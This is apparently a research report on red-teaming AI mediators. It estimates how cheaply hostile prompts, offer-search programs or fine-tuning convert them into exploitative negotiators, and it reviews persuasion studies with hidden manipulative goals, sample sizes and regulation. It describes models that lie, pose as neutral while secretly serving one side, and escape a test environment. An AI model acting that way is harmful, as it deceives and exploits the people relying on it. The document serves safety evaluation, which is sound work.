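Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. Two groups talked with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as moving the participant's money into the riskier of two funds. It was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics with one group, while with the other it was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A third group instead read cards that also favoured one side.

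Participants then faced a choice that seemed to involve real money. They could donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. The percentages below come from the published counts. The first three rows include only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

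| Result | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Staked bonus on strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Donated to campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Gave up bonus for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the model changed many more minds than the cards did, but its effect on spending was smaller. Only the finance experiments showed a statistically significant rise in spending. Participants in those experiments staked the money on whichever strategy they ended up with, and even those who had resisted the model could stake it, so the rise may partly reflect greater confidence after a conversation.

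Manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success. An AI judge looked for eight tactics in the public policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any public policy outcome. Instructions to manipulate did change more minds in health and strengthen more existing views in finance.

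Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on sources of information correlated with more. These correlations may not reflect the tactics' effects, since a model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting. The judge agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult cases, though it was right on 95% of clear examples. A tester who only counted tactics would have rated one version more than three times as harmful as the other, although outcomes for participants differed little.

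Akbulut and colleagues compared a model that had a hidden goal against a baseline of one-sided cards. None of their participants talked to a model that was trying to help them decide. A conversion test would need a different baseline, which for a mediator would be its cooperative version.

### Persuasion training tested on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, most for several minutes. The persuasive effect is the percentage-point difference in average opinion afterwards between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

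One training method fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which raised their effect by only 0.26 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The other method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points on average. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models.

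The failure of imitation is surprising because, in the fundraising experiments, 595 demonstrations raised a small model's takings from two AI holders by 24 points. Asking for money is a different task from changing political opinions, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of human counterparts. But it suggests that a method that works on an AI panel needs to be tested separately on people.

The more successful method doesn't change the persuader's weights and needs little computing compared with the other conversions, but it depends on tens of thousands of conversations with people. At an average of nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take participants about 8,400 hours. An adversary would have to pay for that time unless they already ran a popular chatbot and could collect similar data from its users.

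Prompting models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect to 10.6 points, 27% above the 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The largest gain from training was 51%.

Both methods made the models less accurate. Selecting replies for persuasiveness reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models. The prompt had a larger effect in some models, reducing the share from 78% to 62% in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. But the false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. More persuasive models made more claims overall, and the errors may have been a by-product.

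These gains don't measure exploitation, because a person who changes their mind hasn't necessarily lost anything. As with the buyer of Amazon products, training made the model better at pursuing a goal the prompt had already set.

### People who bargain with AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people bargaining for money against a language model before and after profit training. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chang in which simpler agents, which did not use language, learned to bargain over several issues by playing against themselves. These agents did better than people by making more aggressive opening offers and bargaining for longer. The buyer of Amazon products also learned to make aggressive opening offers.

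The recent experiments use models without special training in bargaining. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students on negotiation courses at an American business school bargain with GPT-5. In one exercise the student sold a property to the model, and the gap between their limits was $200,000 of imaginary money. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of that gap in the 68 completed deals analysed, which gives an exploitation score of about 0.21. In a job negotiation over seven issues it took 46.2% in 40 deals, which is not statistically distinguishable from half.

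The property exercise included something close to a conversion by software. For half the students, GPT-5 ran two private steps before each message, first summarising the student's offers and apparent priorities and then planning its next move. GPT-5's average share was 58.1% without these steps and 62.4% with them. With only 34 students in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

The students' incentives may have affected the results. Students earned course credit and wrote an assignment about their performance, but the cash incentive was a $200 lottery for those who completed a deal. This gave students a reason to accept a poor offer.

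*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka in which pairs bargained for small amounts of real money. Each pair divided 100 points through up to three alternating offers, and every rejection reduced the points' value. People offered less to a GPT-based AI agent than to another person. They accepted unfair offers from the agent more readily when its earnings might go to another participant. A seller's AI would normally work for someone, so a tester should tell participants who receives the model's profit. Otherwise, they may reject offers they would accept in a real sale.

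People can also exploit an AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma often betrayed an AI that had started by cooperating, but that this tendency disappeared once the two sides could exchange messages. An AI's score therefore depends on whether people know they are dealing with an AI, and Cicero's league opponents did not know this.

### Why one task is not enough

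A model that exploits people in one setting may be harmless in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks: dividing tokens, debating, contributing to a shared fund, selling a product and choosing a candidate in a committee. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. Across the ten pairs of tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

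With only six models, each correlation is very noisy. The correlation between two unrelated rankings would be at least 0.6 in either direction about a quarter of the time, and the most extreme correlation observed was −0.60. The average over ten pairs is better evidence that the tasks have no strong ranking in common. The tasks also measured different things, and none used human counterparts. For instance, the sales score counted the seller's misleading answers to a scripted buyer, while the debate score measured how far AI jurors' opinions shifted.

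Results in the human experiments also varied by task. Gemini 3 Pro changed far more minds than the cards in finance but not consistently in health, and GPT-5 took well over half the surplus in a property sale but not in a job negotiation. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures. Results may differ between tasks partly because some tasks make lying easier. In games between models, Zhu and colleagues found that o4-mini told about 6 lies per 100 messages when it negotiated over several issues and 47 when it haggled over a single price. They suggest that claims about costs or rival quotes are harder to check than the terms of a contract.

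A mediator that scores near zero in a test with a single price could still exploit people in a dispute with several issues, where knowing their priorities is more useful. The tester needs to use both kinds of task and score them separately.

### How many participants a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether conversion raises the share of the surplus that a model takes from people by 5 percentage points. One group bargains with the original model and another with the converted one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

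n = 2 × (a + b)² × σ² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, 5 points, and σ is the standard deviation of the share across negotiations. Setting a = 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%. The chance of detecting a real difference depends on b, which is 0.84 for an 80% chance and 1.645 for 95%. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend 95% for safety tests because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

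The margins of error in the business-school study imply a standard deviation, among completed deals, of about 18 points for the property sale and 30 for the job negotiation. About 8% of the property negotiations failed, and counting the model's share in those as zero raises the property sale's standard deviation to about 24.

| Assumed standard deviation | People per group, 80% chance | People per group, 95% chance |
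|---|---|---|
| 18 points (property sale, completed deals) | 204 | 337 |
| 24 points (property sale, all negotiations) | 362 | 599 |
| 30 points (job negotiation, completed deals) | 566 | 936 |

The middle row is the safest guide for a test with a single price. If a converted model drives some people away, leaving out failed negotiations would compare everyone who met the original model with only those who gave in to the converted one. Using that row, the test would need 599 people per group, or 1,198 in all. The comparison of GPT-5 with and without its planning steps had enough students to detect a difference of about 11 points, but not one of 4.

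A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model is safe, since the sample may have been too small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to cause concern. If conversion has no effect, 599 people per group also give a 95% chance of ruling out a change of 5 points in either direction.

The general-model comparison, which tests whether conversion raises a mediator's share by 5 points more than it raises a general model's, needs four groups of people: one for each model before conversion and one for each after. The result combines the random error of all four groups, so each must be twice as large, and the total rises to about 4,800 people. At $4 each, the base payment in one recent bargaining experiment, they would cost roughly $19,000 before bonuses. This is many times the computing cost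 of a typical conversion, so it makes sense to test recipes on an AI panel first and then test only the strongest on people.

The test would need fewer people if each person bargained with both versions in random order. Assuming a person's two results correlate at 0.5, the simple comparison needs about 300 people instead of 1,198. But someone who has just lost badly to one version will probably be more careful with the other, so the tester should check whether each person's first negotiation alone gives a similar answer.

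### A test with small stakes

The stakes have to be real enough for people to bargain seriously and small enough that losing does them no harm. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a workable payment scheme. Each of its 216 participants received $4 for a half-hour session plus their gains from one of two games, chosen at random.

A conversion test could work in a similar way. The participant receives $4 that is never at risk and bargains with the model to buy a token that the tester will redeem for $5. The token costs the model $1. The participant earns a bonus of $2 at the even-split price of $3, and $1 at a price of $4. The program blocks any price above $5, so the worst result is no bonus. It should still record each attempt by the participant to accept a higher price, because such attempts are important evidence of exploitation.

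After the session, the tester raises every bonus below $2 to $2, so nobody ends up worse off than under a fair deal. The tester can't tell participants about this in advance, because they would then have little reason to bargain. An ethics board would have to approve withholding this information.

Before consenting, participants should learn that they will bargain with an AI, that it may try to gain at their expense and say false things, and that they can stop at any time and keep the $4. This warning will probably make them more careful and lower the score. Giving every group the same warning keeps the comparison fair, but the result may understate what the model could take from someone who trusts it.

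Other studies have misled participants more. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) told them that some players were AI agents or under an AI's control, when every player was human. A conversion test can avoid this kind of deception because its AI and its money are real. Apart from the hidden top-up, any false information would come from the model, which makes the debriefing especially important. It should tell participants which of the model's statements were false and what a fair price would have been. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

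These precautions prevent testers from measuring some harms. Testers can't use large sums, and would normally exclude people in financial distress, who may be the easiest to exploit. They also have to limit how adversarial the model is. Akbulut and colleagues say they could prompt it to behave more adversarially with simulated participants than was acceptable with real ones. Haggling over a few dollars stands in for a divorce settlement or a house sale, and Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should first show that results on these safe tasks predict results on other, similar tasks.

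### How far simulated people can replace participants

Using a language model to simulate the human counterpart costs little and avoids harming participants, but it may change how the model under test behaves. In conversations with simulated participants, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice those seen with people, though the model also manipulated people more often when told to.

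Simulated players sometimes respond to a change in the opposite direction from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared the two in a game where four players can each contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a shared pot. Letting players punish each other raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of the simulated players. A tester who used simulated players to study whether the threat of retaliation restrains an exploitative model would probably get the wrong answer.

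Groups can also create similar total surplus while behaving differently. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, describes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of language models created about the same total. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. An aggressive converted model might do well against the cautious models but lose many deals with people.

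Simulations can still reduce the number of people a test needs. The review describes a method that treats a model's predictions as possibly useful information about people, without assuming that they are right:

estimate = average prediction for many simulated people + average of (actual − predicted) for the real participants

The second term corrects any consistent error in the predictions. If the model predicts an average share of 70% for the converted negotiator, but real participants lose 10 points less than predicted, the estimate is 60%. If predictions correlate with people's actual results at 0.5, the best weighting of the two sources cuts the number of participants needed by about a quarter, from 599 per group to about 450. A correlation of 0.8 cuts it by nearly two thirds, to about 216. If the predictions are uncorrelated with the results, the test still needs about 599. Only a pilot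 with real people can establish the correlation, and the tester would have to measure it separately for the original and converted models, since a simulation may predict responses to fair offers much better than responses to pressure.

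## How to test agents built for mediation or diplomacy

Before releasing a mediation agent, a developer could test it unmodified, with instructions its users could give it, or after retraining that an adversary could carry out. The same agent may look harmless in one of these tests and dangerous in another.

Most people will only deal with the released version of an agent, and it is the cheapest version to test. Testing it also holds the developer responsible for what it built rather than for what someone else might build from it. But the result doesn't show how the agent will behave after a customer rewrites the prompt, which can take minutes and no technical skill. Rewriting the prompt is the easiest misuse and probably the most common, which is the case for testing with hostile instructions.

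The reason to retrain the mediator before judging it is that some releases cannot be undone. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, and the model had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote.

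The right choice therefore depends on what an adversary can reach.

| Access | What an adversary can change | Version to test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service with fixed instructions | Only their own messages | As released, including attempts to talk it out of its instructions |
| Closed service with customer instructions | The prompt, and any program built around the service | With the best hostile prompt and program |
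| Service with fine-tuning | Also the training data or reward, within the provider's limits | Retrained within those limits |
| Downloadable weights | Everything | Retrained up to the adversary's likely budget |
| Stolen weights | Everything | The same, with the chance of theft considered separately |

Casper and colleagues note that researchers have removed safeguards through fine-tuning services, and that nobody can reliably detect harmful training data that an adversary has disguised. An adversary fine-tuning a negotiation model would hardly need to disguise the data, because transcripts of hard haggling look like ordinary sales training. Instead of relying on screening the data, the provider could test each customer's fine-tuned model against a panel of counterparts before deploying it.

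The parties to a mediation may also belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that no single organisation's controls can reach every agent in such a setting. For example, a buyer can't check whether a mediator supplied by the seller still has its original instructions. A platform that serves both sides could hold the instructions and show them to each.

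### What companies and regulators require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and additional severe harm could reasonably result. The definition contains no number. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, criticises it for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

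A mediator converted into an adversarial negotiator might not meet the threshold for harmful manipulation. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the threshold concerns direct interactions between people and AI, so it would not cover a model that exploits other companies' AI buyers. King also distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses, from persuasion with facts and evidence. A seller that opens with a high price and concedes slowly fits neither description well. DeepMind planned to study manipulation by AI agents next.

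The framework requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the original case for release. Google DeepMind decides this by looking at features such as a model's size, origin and scores on general tests. A mediation version that predicted people much better but scored the same on general tests might therefore not get a second assessment, although the company may also run short versions of its manipulation tests.

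OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which contains its main capability thresholds (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on use and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the same update for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Both changes affect AI mediators, because a converted mediator is a fine-tuned model whose danger lies in influencing people.

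Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026 as one of four systemic risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. This may be reasonable for a closed service, where the company can see the conversations, but a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer.

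The same document describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A converted mediator that took an extra $500 from each of two million people would reach that sum, but the losses would come from two million separate negotiations, which might not count as one incident.

These rules may change again. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September the company still used the existing framework to classify its Astra model's hacking ability, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In October it revised its rules for model behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists honesty and human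 agency among the new rules' five core values, and adds that current models don't yet fully reflect the rules. Such rules shape the released mediator but do not restrain a retrained one. A conversion test would fit naturally into the safety reviews described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which take place before each stage of a model's use.

European law goes further, at least in its written requirements. Providers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks in their most powerful models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among them. The Code's definition covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it fits a diplomatic agent better than an agent that sells rice. Under the Code, providers should also bring out a model's abilities as fully as realistic misusers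 could, for example by fine-tuning it. This supports testing a retrained version of a mediator if misusers could retrain it themselves.

However, few developers have to follow this part of the Code. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the *AI Act Documents* page of the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary guidance on the misuse of general-purpose models. It uses a marginal-risk approach, which *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises as assessing the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools an actor already has. CSIS recommends that testers name the actor, the obstacle the model removes and the obstacles that remain. For example, a company that already sells through a chatbot has customers and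 may lack only bargaining skill, so a converted mediator could remove its last obstacle, whereas a new fraudster would still have to find victims.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third line

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can legally become its provider in the EU and take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

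The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include a way to estimate training computation from the hardware. Assuming that each processor runs at its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second gives an upper bound, because real training never sustains that speed. The table compares three amounts of training with the lower of the two thresholds, about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

| Training | GPU-hours | Operations, at most | Share of the lower line |
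|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-hour run in Trust-and-Split | 12 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.13% |
| One full Edinburgh run | 192 | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.1% |
| The whole Edinburgh project | about 3,000 | 1.1 × 10²² | 32% |

A full Edinburgh run used at most a fiftieth of the computing that would make its author a provider. Against the threshold for models with systemic risk, the share would be a hundred times smaller. The rule spares small modifiers from a provider's duties, as intended, but it is useless as a warning of danger because it depends on how much computing someone used, not on what the modified model can do.

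The mediator's developer would probably fall below the compute thresholds too. At the 1,000 GPU-hours assumed in an earlier example, mediation training would use at most 11% of the lower threshold. The duty to assess harmful manipulation would then fall on the general model's provider, if on anyone, and that provider may not know the mediator exists. The AI Act separately bans systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, however little compute they need, but this ban doesn't require anyone to test a mediator beforehand.

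### Claiming that a mediator can't exploit people

A developer might try to show that its mediator could not exploit people even after someone tried to make it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) calls this an inability argument. The paper discusses a model that manipulates its developer's staff, but the reasoning also applies to a mediator.

The direct version of the argument rests on tests in which the model tries its best and fails. The tester first removes the effect of safety training, for instance by using a version that doesn't refuse or by training the model to manipulate. The tests should include human participants and a wide range of situations. As an example of a threshold, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. If it never succeeds, the number of attempts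 n has to satisfy

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which gives n = 4,603. At $4 per participant, that would cost about $18,400 for each task before bonuses.

This threshold suits attacks that either work or fail, such as talking an employee out of a password, but not haggling, where even a fair negotiator will sometimes get most of the surplus by luck. For a mediator, the tester could instead require 99% confidence that the average exploitation score stays below a stated level, such as 0.2. That level should leave a margin for better tools and training after release. With similar caution, OpenAI treats the result of a single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do.

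The indirect version of the argument, that the model lacks an ability manipulation requires, is close to worthless for a mediator. Dassanayake and colleagues name three such abilities: knowing one's own situation, planning, and working out what other people believe and want. A good mediator has the last by design, so the argument would have to rest mainly on weak planning, and a short search program can supply the planning. Dassanayake and colleagues also warn that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and they prefer direct tests in any case.

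### A test protocol

The tester starts with three models of equal size: the mediator, the general model its developer built it from, and a copy of that general model trained on the same kinds of negotiation without a reward for fairness. The third model follows the experiment proposed for Trust-and-Split.

Each starting model then goes through the same series of budgets:

1. No changes, with the model's original instructions.
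2. Two days of staff time to write and try hostile instructions.
3. Another week of staff time to build a program that uses the model's predictions to search for the most profitable offer.
4. Up to 600 demonstrations and 12 GPU-hours of training, in addition to everything above.
5. The same with 48 GPU-hours.
6. The same with 192 GPU-hours.

The tester does a separate run for each training budget, using the best method that budget allows. They make the same number of attempts to find a good recipe for each of the three models, and first check the recipe on a password-locked model.

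The models train on single-price sales of one set of goods and are scored on games they have not seen: sales of other goods, contracts with several terms, and mediated disputes. In the disputes, the model still presents itself as neutral but secretly works for one side. Both sides tell it their priorities in private, then accept or reject its proposals. This game deserves the most attention because people tell a mediator things they would not tell an opponent.

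The panel contains scripted opponents, AI models with published weights and, for the most important comparisons, people. The tester reports each opponent's results separately.

Five random seeds per training budget would be a reasonable minimum. The tester should compare the starting models by their average over the seeds, but also report the best seed, because an adversary can train several models and keep the most effective. If a recipe works in three quarters of runs, an adversary who repeats a 192-GPU-hour run until it succeeds will use 256 GPU-hours on average (192 / 0.75).

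The tester records the model's own gain, the counterpart's loss and the share of negotiations that end in a deal. To measure deception, a judge reads the messages with the offers removed and counts false statements about facts that the tester set, such as the model's reservation price.

The tester stops adding budget when four times as much training raises the average score by less than 0.05 for all three models. Under this rule, the Amazon buyer's run would have continued past its plateau. The tester must also set a spending cap in advance, based on what the likely adversary could spend. A few thousand dollars may be enough for a mediator of consumer disputes. The cap for a diplomatic agent should be much higher, because it might attract a foreign government, and computing costs of this size are trivial for a government. If the score is still rising at the cap, the tester should say so and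 not report the last value as the model's limit.

With budgets of up to 192 GPU-hours per run, training three models with five seeds each takes 3,780 GPU-hours in total, or about $8,700 to $24,600 at the rental prices used earlier. Staff and human participants would cost extra.

### Reading a decision from the results

The results below are invented. Own gain is the mediator's gain, counterpart loss is the loss to the parties it deals with, and false statements are those the mediator makes. Gain and loss are changes relative to the mediator's released version, expressed as shares of the surplus.

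| Budget | Mediator's exploitation score | Practised model's score | General model's score | Own gain | Counterpart's loss | False statements per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | – | – | 1 |
| Instructions | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 4 |
| Instructions and search program | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 12 GPU-hours | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 12 |
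| 48 GPU-hours | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 192 GPU-hours | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 19 |

The last step adds at most 0.04 to any model's score, so the tester can stop there. At a threshold of 0.5, conversion takes 12 GPU-hours for the mediator and 48 for the other two models. If the standard deviation of scores between seeds is 0.1, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.06. The mediator's lead of 0.25 over the general model at 12 GPU-hours is then about four standard errors, while its lead of 0.03 at 192 GPU-hours could easily be due to chance.

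Suppose the developer decided before the test to restrict any form of access that lets the converted model score above 0.4 and at least 0.1 higher than the general model at the same budget. The first condition tests whether the converted model is dangerous, and the second tests whether mediation training made it so.

A closed service with fixed instructions passes, provided users can't get the mediator to ignore them. A service that lets customers write instructions fails, because a customer could add the search program and reach 0.46, compared with 0.25 for the general model. The program has to query the mediator about many hypothetical offers before it makes each real one, so the developer could limit such queries and repeat the test. A fine-tuning service fails at 12 GPU-hours, so the developer would need to screen each customer's model on the panel before allowing its use.

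Downloadable weights also fail the test, though the decision is closer than it looks. The general model reaches 0.58 with another 36 GPU-hours, which cost only $82 to $234, so withholding the mediator would hardly matter to someone who knows how to train models. But the search program requires only an ordinary programmer, and with it the mediator does much better than the general model. The value of withholding the weights depends on how many potential adversaries can write such a program but can't run reinforcement learning. Most of the mediator's lead in that row, 0.18 of 0.21, remains against the practised model, so that part comes from mediation training rather than familiarity with bargaining. If a separate module makes the predictions, the developer could keep that module private, publish the rest and run the test again.

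The search program also triples the exploitation score without adding false statements, because it changes the offers but not the messages. A developer who monitored only for lies would miss this conversion.

### Should a low conversion cost restrict release?

A low conversion cost lets more people exploit others with the model, and a published model stays available. Casper and colleagues add that even a safeguard that survives thousands of training steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars to remove. They consider it unclear whether the need for training data is a serious obstacle. Mediation models also pose a risk that general models don't, because a converted copy could keep the name and manner of a mediator that people have learned to trust. Couples in a divorce or workers in a pay dispute might confide in it.

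General models may be just as cheap to convert, which is a problem for restricting release on these grounds. The Edinburgh sellers and the Amazon buyer had no mediation training, and a full run cost at most about $1,400 in computing. A rule against publishing any model that someone could convert for $2,000 would cover much more than mediators, including models that people use mainly for programming or translation. This objection fits DeepMind's framework, under which one more release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

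If an available general model is already as dangerous as a mediator, withholding the mediator would protect few people, but this doesn't show that either model is harmless. The argument also gets easier to make with every release, as OpenAI's researchers warned about gpt-oss. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, and one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021. Testers could compare each mediator with both a general model from 2026, kept as a permanent reference, and the best current model. The first comparison would reveal a gradual rise in danger, and the second would show how much a particular restriction could still achieve.

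Withholding a mediator also means losing its benefits. People preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and an AI mediator could serve disputes too small to justify hiring a human. Published weights let both parties run the same copy and check that nobody has altered it, whereas users of a closed service have to trust the company. A buyer's agent with the same predictive skill could also warn the buyer that an offer is far from an even split. Nobody has measured these benefits on the same scale as the harm, so a developer can't subtract one from the other.

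Gradual release avoids some of this choice. Casper and colleagues describe intermediate stages before a developer publishes the weights, such as a trial with a small group or a fine-tuning service that the developer monitors. They argue that the developer would usually want to leave customers' training data unrestricted during these stages, so that it can see realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. For a mediator, this would show whether customers try to convert it, which laboratory tests cannot show.

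A low conversion cost alone is a weak reason to restrict a mediator, because most models of similar ability are probably also cheap to convert. A much better reason is that the converted mediator far outperforms the general model at a budget many people can afford. A developer should also confirm that advantage in negotiations with people before giving up the benefits of publication.

### Making and storing converted models

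The protocol creates the kind of model the developer is worried about. Three starting models, three training budgets and five seeds produce 45 trained negotiators. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each negotiator's LoRA weights take up less than about 160 megabytes, so they are easy to delete but also easy to copy.

How much protection the converted model and its recipe need depends on what a thief would gain. If a similar conversion of a public model costs a few hundred dollars, stealing the converted weights saves the thief little. The recipe may be more useful to a thief, because it took weeks of failed attempts to develop and would probably work on the next model. The developer should therefore guard the hostile prompts, the search program and the demonstrations at least as carefully as the weights, but can still publish the games, the panel and the cost curve. CSIS similarly recommends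 disclosing enough for auditors to check the methods, but no instructions that would help with misuse.

DeepMind recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for models that reach its manipulation threshold. This can include background checks for staff with sensitive access, isolated environments for untrusted inputs and a 24-hour response team. DeepMind advises against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can develop defences. These measures would suit a converted version of a company's most capable mediator. For a small model built on public weights, encryption and a short list of people with access may be enough.

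The converted model should also be isolated during the test. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A bargaining test doesn't need an internet connection. The AI opponents can run on the same machines as the model, and a relay program can pass only text and prices between the model and human participants. The model should never have access to real accounts or payments.

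After scoring, the developer can delete most of the 45 files and keep the transcripts, scores and random seeds. One encrypted copy of the strongest negotiator may be worth keeping to test future defences or settle a dispute over the results. If anyone needs one of the deleted models, the training recipe and seed should be enough to reproduce it closely.
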